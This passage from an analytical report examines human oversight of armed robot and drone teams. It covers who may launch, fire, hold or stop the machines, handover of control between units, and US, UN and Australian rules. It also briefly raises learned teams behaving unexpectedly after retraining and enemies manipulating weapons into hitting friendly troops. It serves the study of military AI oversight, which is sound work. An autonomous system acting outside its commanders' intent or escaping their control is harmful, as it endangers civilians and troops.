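|---|---|---|
| Launch | Platoon leader, inside an area the company commander has cleared | The company commander knows where other units are |
| Approve a shot | One named person who can see the target, with a named deputy | Two people may each assume that the other has checked |
| Hold fire | Any soldier in the platoon | A mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken shot |
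| Move, land or switch off a robot | Platoon leader or tablet operator | A badly placed stop can be dangerous |
| Hand over to another unit | Company commander, once both operators confirm | Someone must be in charge throughout |

Under this arrangement, a lieutenant who sees children in a courtyard could hold the robot's fire without disobeying a company commander who can't be reached. The lieutenant would still need authority over the robot's movement to stop it from driving in, so the deputy rule should probably cover movement too.

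New equipment is making the decision to hand over control more common. In May 2026, US Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, launched a small attack drone from the ground, then handed control to operators in a UH-1Y Venom helicopter orbiting miles away. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*, reports that the aim was to see whether helicopters could extend the reach of cheap drones. The Marines also tested dropping a drone from the moving helicopter. Captain Quinton Thornbury, a pilot, said the purpose was to find out whether the drop was feasible and whether a crew could steer the drone from the back of the aircraft.

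These are technical aims, and the published account doesn't cover who authorised the transfer or how each side knew it had happened. The test involved one drone that a person flew by watching its video, so whoever held the controls had nearly all the control over it. Even then, the timing of the transfer can matter. If the ground operator lets go five seconds before the helicopter crew takes over, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres with nobody steering. If both have the controls for those five seconds, the drone may receive contradictory orders.

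A robot team is harder to hand over because much of the leader's authority isn't visible in the controls. The helicopter crew would need to know the boundary, the firm limits, the tasks under way and any unanswered requests. The platoon leader's earlier approvals should probably lapse, since the crew hasn't seen the evidence for them. The crew would also lack the platoon leader's experience with this version of the robots' learned policy, so it wouldn't know, for example, what it means when a robot hovers at a fork. American policy requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a way that fits the operators' training, so a crew that has never trained with the armed robots shouldn't be given control of them.

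Splitting authority over a team may be worse than handing over the whole team. Suppose the helicopter crew takes the two ground robots and the platoon leader keeps the six drones. If the ground robots and drones still coordinate, the crew's order to a ground robot can draw two drones away from the streets the platoon leader was watching. Neither the crew nor the platoon leader then controls what the team does, even though each has clear authority over some of the machines.

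### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes unarmed robots. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate".

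Judgement differs from approval because a commander can exercise it before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This is closer to meaningful human command than to meaningful human control, although the directive is older than Hepworth and colleagues' argument.

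The defence official who spoke to NOTUS also said the directive keeps a human operator in the loop, but the 2023 text doesn't require that. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve such a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the definition had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

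Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. No clause specifies how fast deactivation must be, so a stop that takes 23 seconds could satisfy the procedure even if the robot reaches the gate in 20.

Some weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before soldiers receive them. Many weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect a base or a crewed vehicle.

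This review might not apply to any of the eight machines in the village. The six drones carry no weapons. The two ground robots are semi-autonomous if a person selects each target, and they are exempt as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves. Adding such a mode would end the exemption even if soldiers normally left it off, because the directive covers weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. This matters because a weapon like Patriot can switch from firing only with a person's permission to firing unless someone objects.

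Leaving unarmed drones out of the rules makes sense for a drone that only takes pictures, but less sense when a learned team of drones decides which house to report and an armed robot waits outside it. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon in its own right, which would require a new definition.

### When a weapon changes through learning

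The directive does not mention weapons that keep learning during a mission, but its general rules about changes cover learning. Testing before a weapon enters service must include an analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when its parts work together. This analysis is the right place to look for such behaviour in a robot team.

After initial operational testing, the U.S. Department of Defense's chief tester decides how much further testing each change needs. Engineers first check that critical safety features still work. They also look for new operating states, such as searching, waiting or flying home. According to the department, a new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

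An armed team could pass all of this and still confuse its leader if retraining reversed the meaning of a hover at a fork. The team would search, hover and fly home both before and after retraining, so no new state would appear, and a check of safety features wouldn't reveal the change. The directive does require armed services to review training periodically so that operators understand how a system works, but periodic reviews may be too infrequent for a team that changes overnight.

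The senior officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and put it outside the earlier approval. A service can ask a working group for advice on whether this review is needed. "Substantially" has no numerical definition. Counting software changes would be a poor guide for neural networks, because every setting may change while the behaviour stays almost the same, or a small adjustment may reverse an important behaviour. It would be better to compare how the old and new networks act in the same recorded situations.

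The directive also requires technology that is transparent to the relevant personnel and that they can audit and explain. Scharre (2023) links this wording, new in 2023, to the spread of deep learning, where engineers often can't explain a network's outputs. Current explanations of learned teams give people so little information that a strict reading would rule out many learned coordination policies on armed robots. The directive softens the requirement by tying it to the possible consequences of a mistaken attack or outside interference.

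In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't cover the requirement for human judgement or the ordinary testing rules.

### Changes under way in Washington

The 2023 text may no longer be the latest. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum to speed up the military's use of AI. It seems doubtful that the memorandum removed the human-judgement requirement, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that it "apparently" did. Five months later, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, which would hardly have been necessary if the memorandum had already replaced its main clause. That summer, the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established.

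The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June, ordered the department to issue the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The stated aims include AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Accounts of the order published in June and July predate the deadline, so they don't show whether the department met it.

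A yearly review could help if it brought in lessons from accidents and trials. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would happen if a revision instead shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement. He also raised the possibility that an enemy could manipulate a hastily introduced weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians, so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. An enemy could attempt this with a learned team by finding a pattern in its behaviour that its supervisors didn't know about.

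Outsiders have few ways to check how the existing rules work. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

Congress may put some of the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific requirements. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, fall back to manual control if something failed, and give their controllers enough data to monitor them. They would also have to record which targets they selected and the logic behind each choice. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and create a repository for failures, unintended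 behaviour and near misses.

This is a committee's text and has no legal force unless both houses pass it and the president signs it. It would still help anyone trying to find out why a robot team did something substantially more than the directive does. Recording the "logic" behind a learned policy's choice may be difficult, but engineers could at least record what each robot sensed, which version of the policy it was running and what it did.

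The committee also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose responsibilities would include training, doctrine and operations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a similar plan on 30 September, and that each armed service would set up a component under the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command did not yet exist as of early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command initially operating by 1 October.

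A new combatant command needs legislation. The officials setting it up wrote in their memo of 30 November that Hegseth could delegate the authority available to him if Congress didn't act. Their mission statement covers building cheap uncrewed systems quickly, keeping them in service and adapting them, but it doesn't mention oversight. Still, a single headquarters could give every unit the same procedure for handing over a robot. A Marine helicopter crew and an Army platoon would need that before either could safely take over the other's robots.

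### Rules beyond the United States

The Australian Defence Force's 2024 publication on command, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, treats a clear statement of intent as essential to mission command. It makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everyone in the organisation understands the problem, and it describes trust as mutual and dependent on competence at the task. The doctrine is about people, so it is unclear what "everyone" means when eight members of the team are robots. If a platoon leader applied it literally, someone would have to show that the robots had understood the order, and there is no established test for that.

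A United Nations group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. Hepworth and colleagues report that by 2025 the group had moved away from "meaningful human control" and adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American preference for judgement with the older idea of control. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate levels", because a government can decide that the context calls for very little. The group works by consensus, which favours wording that countries can interpret in their own ways.

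The United States and China may also have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to this, but no written statement released after the talks included it. Even if both sides meant it, "involved" could describe a general who approved a whole campaign or a soldier who approved one shot. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

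### A person present, or proof that oversight works?

Most of these rules call for a person to have a role. Far fewer call for evidence that the person can do the job.

| Rule | Status | Evidence it demands about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, weapons needing senior review | 2023 text, update ordered | A demonstration, before fielding, that people can exercise judgement |
| US directive, other armed robots | 2023 text, update ordered | Tests of the weapon and certification that operators are trained |
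| US directive, unarmed robots | Not covered | None |
| Senate committee provisions | Draft | Tests, target records and incident reports |
| Australian command doctrine | Published in 2024 | None specific to robots |
| UN experts' phrase | Wording from 2025 | None |
| US–China understanding | Spoken account only | None |

The American senior review sets the strongest requirement. Before a weapon enters service, the three officials must verify that its capabilities, displays, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. The earlier review, before development, covers only whether the design would make this possible. A demonstration provides real evidence, and a good one could include planted faults and deadlines that operators can miss.

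A much weaker demonstration would also satisfy the clause, such as a well-rested operator supervising two robots on a clear day and stopping one when asked. The clause doesn't specify how many robots the operator must supervise, how many problems they must notice or how quickly they must act. Satisfying it therefore doesn't ensure that oversight meets all three parts of the test for meaningful oversight. An army could add such thresholds without rewriting the directive, since each service already designs its own tests and training.

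For armed robots outside the senior review, a service must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement. This shows that a soldier completed a course, as the Patriot crews had, but not that the soldier will exercise judgement in the field. The Senate draft would add evidence from real operations through an incident repository, but it would record near misses only if someone noticed them. The riflemen may walk past the unsearched lane and never learn that they were in danger. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request for the coming year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
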